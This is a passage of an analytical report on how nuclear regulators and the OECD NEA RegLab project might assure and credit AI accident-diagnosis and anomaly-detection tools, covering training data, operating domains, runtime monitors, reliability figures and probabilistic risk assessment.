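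Today's diagnosis tools would have difficulty meeting this standard. Håkansson and Blackett report that about two-thirds of the applications in an earlier survey that recorded data sources used simulated data. Adelard says building confidence in a model trained only on simulations will be hard, because every simulation simplifies and even small changes in the data can affect the model in ways that developers don't understand. Adelard suggests using simulated data to fill gaps in other data instead. Håkansson and Blackett also want researchers to prioritize real plant data.

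This advice is of limited use for rare accidents. Real data could cover normal operation and ordinary trips, but nearly all the examples of tube ruptures would still come from a simulator. Adelard does not say how accurate that simulator would have to be.

Developers also have to decide how common each type of event should be in the data. If the proportions match real operation, the data will contain very few accidents and the tool may handle them badly. Adelard therefore suggests adding examples where a failure would be especially hazardous, such as extra leaks in the training data for a leak detector. This resembles dividing tests by risk instead of by use. The extra examples could make the tool report leaks too readily when readings are ambiguous, so developers would need to check for false alarms on data with realistic proportions.

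### Operating limits and unfamiliar conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For conventional software, limits on the inputs may be enough to define it. Adelard argues that for an AI tool the domain must also include how common different inputs are, because training favours the common ones. An accident can therefore fall outside the domain even if every reading is within its usual range.

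Adelard distinguishes a safe region of plant conditions, in which the system as a whole remains safe, from an effective region, in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the tool works. The conditions in which the plant normally uses the tool, called the operational envelope, should lie inside both. Suppose an owner wants credit for using the tool to diagnose a tube rupture in which a safety pump also fails. The envelope would have to include that accident, but if the supplier had tested only ordinary ruptures, the accident would lie outside the effective region.

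Three kinds of monitor could warn that a tool is leaving these regions:

- An environment monitor checks whether the inputs belong to the domain, as SCOPE's distance score does.
- A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty in the tool itself, such as an answer that changes when the readings change slightly.
- A behaviour monitor checks the tool's outputs against fixed limits, much as a simulation checked each boron or water injection proposed by the load-following networks.

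Adelard concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to detect out-of-distribution errors. A monitor trained on the same data as the tool has many of the same weaknesses, and its designers have to assume that those data match the conditions that will occur in the plant. SCOPE's uneven detection rates support this caution. Adelard wants designers to use the hazard analysis to explore the consequences of undetected errors. An analyst could do the same in a PRA by assuming that the crew gets no warning from the monitor in an accident missing from the training data.

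A narrower domain would be easier to check, for example if a plant switched its anomaly detector off at low power. But Adelard acknowledges that the more tightly a plant restricts a tool, the less it gains from the tool's ability to handle new cases. A plant also can't switch off an accident diagnosis tool at low power, because crews need it after a trip, when power is low.

### Reliability figures

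Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, whether reliability is measured as probability of failure on demand or as failures per year. This is partly because both kinds of evidence in the British guidance are weaker for AI. Good practice for AI development is still changing, and following it would remove errors less reliably than in conventional software, because developers can't trace a wrong answer to a particular design decision. Independent assessors often have little to examine except the tool's answers to test inputs.

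Credit is still possible under this conclusion, because a diagnosis tool only has to make crews more reliable than they would be alone. If a crew would fail once in 20 times without the tool, even a tool that was wrong once in 100 times could help, provided the crew could recover from most of the tool's mistakes.

Adelard also doubts that testing can provide enough evidence. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the pressure at which a pump should start, and expect predictable behaviour between them. An AI tool may have no clear boundaries, and it can fail far from any that do exist. Proving that the tool has no defects could therefore require testing every possible input.

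That is a strong objection to claiming that a tool has no defects, but a weaker one to claiming a failure rate. Statistical testing with randomly chosen accidents does not assume that the tool behaves smoothly between tests. Adelard's concern that people would have to judge each test result also matters less here, because testers already know which accident the simulator is running. The more serious problem, which Adelard also raises, is that test data split off from the training data can't reveal flaws that both share.

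Some tools attach a confidence value to each answer. Adelard advises against treating this value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation, which would rule out putting DARE's "instantaneous success rate" directly into a PRA. It also says operators should not rely on these values while using the tool. In a passage that Adelard quotes, CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest AI systems may need to show their uncertainty and sound an alarm when their performance is questionable. The two positions are compatible if the alarm only prompts the crew to check the answer, and the absence of an alarm does not count as evidence that the answer is right.

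Any figure would also apply to only one version of the tool. Even changing the order of the training data can alter a model's behaviour significantly, so Adelard expects complete revalidation after any change to the data, model or training process. It considers it unlikely that a tool that keeps learning during operation could be justified.

### Justifying a tool that will sometimes fail

Because the tool can't support the safety claim alone, Adelard focuses on the whole system, including its operators, instruments and safeguards. An owner could argue that the plant can tolerate the tool's failures, that something else will prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the tool prevents more risk than it adds. A safety case may use all three arguments for different hazards.

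Tolerating failure works best for tools with limited outputs. If a controller can only adjust a flow within a range that is always safe, no wrong output can directly cause an accident. Adelard points out that a random number generator would meet the same condition, so the owner must also show that the AI does something useful. The safety argument is harder to make for a diagnosis tool, because its output can influence anything the crew do.

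Adelard ranks tools by increasing autonomy, as those that give information, those that give advice, those with limited control, and fully autonomous systems. It recommends developing ways to assure the first three before attempting the last. Autonomy helps indicate how many things a tool might do, but it is a poor guide to how much harm one mistake could cause. A classifier that only displays "tube rupture" ranks near the bottom, yet in a rare accident its mistake could matter more than one made by a tightly limited controller.

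An owner who argues that something other than the AI tool will prevent harm usually has to rely on people, because if a conventional system could do the tool's job, the plant would probably use it instead. Adelard expects operators to understand the task well enough to do it themselves, perhaps with conventional tools. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" achieves little unless that person can recognise a problem and act in time. Some mistakes give no outward sign because a wrong answer can look plausible.

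Adelard describes one arrangement in which the crew and the tool make separate judgements, an alert is raised if they disagree, and the crew makes the final decision. This could catch the crew's mistakes in a known accident, but if the accident is absent from the tool's training data, a crew with the right diagnosis might lose time investigating a false alert. Human reliability analysts could measure both effects in a simulator, but they would have to include accidents absent from the training data.

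The third argument, that the tool's benefits outweigh its risks, is the only one that leads directly to credit. It could also work without a detection rate. In the earlier invented example, a crew fail in 5% of known accidents without the tool and 1.2% with it, a drop of 3.8 percentage points. Under the worst assumptions about unseen accidents, the tool never gives a warning and its wrong advice always leads to core damage, so the crew's failure probability in those accidents rises by 95 points, from 5% to 100%. The tool still lowers total risk if the crew face known accidents more than 25 times as often as unseen ones (95 ÷ 3.8).

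This calculation would let an owner avoid the least defensible numbers, but the owner would still need evidence for the improvement in known accidents and an upper limit on how often unseen accidents happen. Operating history provides only a weak limit. ALARP would also require the owner to consider whether better procedures, more training or a conventional alarm could provide the same benefit with less uncertainty. Adelard leaves the comparison of risks to each application and gives no worked example with a PRA.

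### A mock case for an anomaly detector

Regulators have also tried assessing a hypothetical AI tool. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) coordinates the International RegLab Project, in which regulators, plant owners and technology developers discuss a possible use of AI before anyone applies for permission. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) gives the project's dates as March 2025 to September 2027. The project follows a British pilot and an earlier international one. About 30 people attended the first cycle's in-person workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

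In the first cycle of the OECD NEA project, participants examined a tool that would detect anomalies in plant data in real time. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes how they developed a use case from a problem statement, wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and then examined these over two workshops. They thought the tool could improve safety margins, detect deviations early and reduce costs, but found that justifying it technically remained a challenge.

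The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* identifies explainability and data assurance as the two main difficulties. Participants wanted AI systems to provide "quantifiable, auditable justifications", but concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety consequences are high. This makes sense for accidents missing from the training data. A classifier might correctly attribute its diagnosis of "tube rupture" to rising radiation and falling pressure, but the diagnosis could still be wrong if another accident produced the same signs. Adelard is more sceptical and thinks current AI can't meaningfully explain its outputs at all.

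For data, participants suggested independent verification, records that auditors can trace, and tight boundaries to keep a tool within the conditions it was trained on. Such boundaries need careful design for an anomaly detector, which is meant to notice readings unlike its training data. If the plant switched the detector off whenever readings looked unfamiliar, the detector would never report a new fault, so the boundary would have to depend on something else, such as the plant's power level or whether operators had started a planned test.

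Participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would in effect credit the tool, because the plant would accept a smaller margin, relying on the tool to detect problems in time. They stressed diverse and redundant barriers in response. For high-stakes decisions, fixed rules or a physics model could check the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a conventional analysis. Nuclear News gives no reliability figure that would justify a smaller margin.

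A physics-based check could catch some of an AI tool's mistakes in rare accidents. If the tool reports a tube rupture but the amount of water in the steam generators doesn't fit one, a conservation-of-mass calculation might expose the mistake, even without examples of the real accident. The check would still depend on working instruments, and it would miss the mistake if the real accident left the amounts of water consistent with a rupture.

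The first report recommends working groups on verification standards, practical boundaries for AI, defence in depth, training, and consistent data formats, but none on crediting AI in a PRA. The second cycle covered AI agents that plan maintenance, either with human supervision or fully autonomously. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a workshop on these agents in Korea in May 2026 and names remote operations as the next topic.

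### What regulators might accept in a rare accident

The table shows how the main approaches would apply to a tube rupture with further equipment failures that were missing from a tool's training data. The last two columns are inferences, because the documents do not discuss such a case.

| Approach | Proposed by | What would happen in the accident | Possible credit for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
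| Keep the tool within a defined domain | Adelard, NEA | The tool would switch off, if its limits excluded the accident | None |
| Monitor the tool and hand over to people | Adelard | The crew would take over, if they noticed the problem in time | None in this accident |
| Rest the safety claim on other systems | Adelard, NEA | Other systems would protect the plant whatever the tool reported | None |
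| Show that benefits outweigh risks | Adelard | The crew might follow wrong advice, and the owner would count this as added risk | None here, but some in known accidents |

All four approaches would let a plant use the tool without claiming that it works in this accident. They are consistent with Bye's argument for confining AI and leaving safety to conventional systems. To get credit for the tool in the accident itself, an owner would have to add that accident to the evidence by simulating it and testing crews with and without the tool.

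The regulators' documents give an owner little guidance on how to do that. The owner would need to know how closely a simulator must match the plant, how many crews and accidents to test, and whether a few failures would be acceptable. The owner would also need a rule for how the PRA should treat failures that the tool and the crew share. Adelard recognises common-cause failures among similar AI tools but gives no way to estimate their probability.

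RegLab could help answer these questions by repeating its exercise with an accident diagnosis tool. The participants would choose one sequence from a PRA, such as a tube rupture with a failed safety pump, and receive a mock application to credit the tool with a specific reduction in the crew's failure probability. Each regulator would state whether it would accept that credit and, if not, what further evidence it would need.
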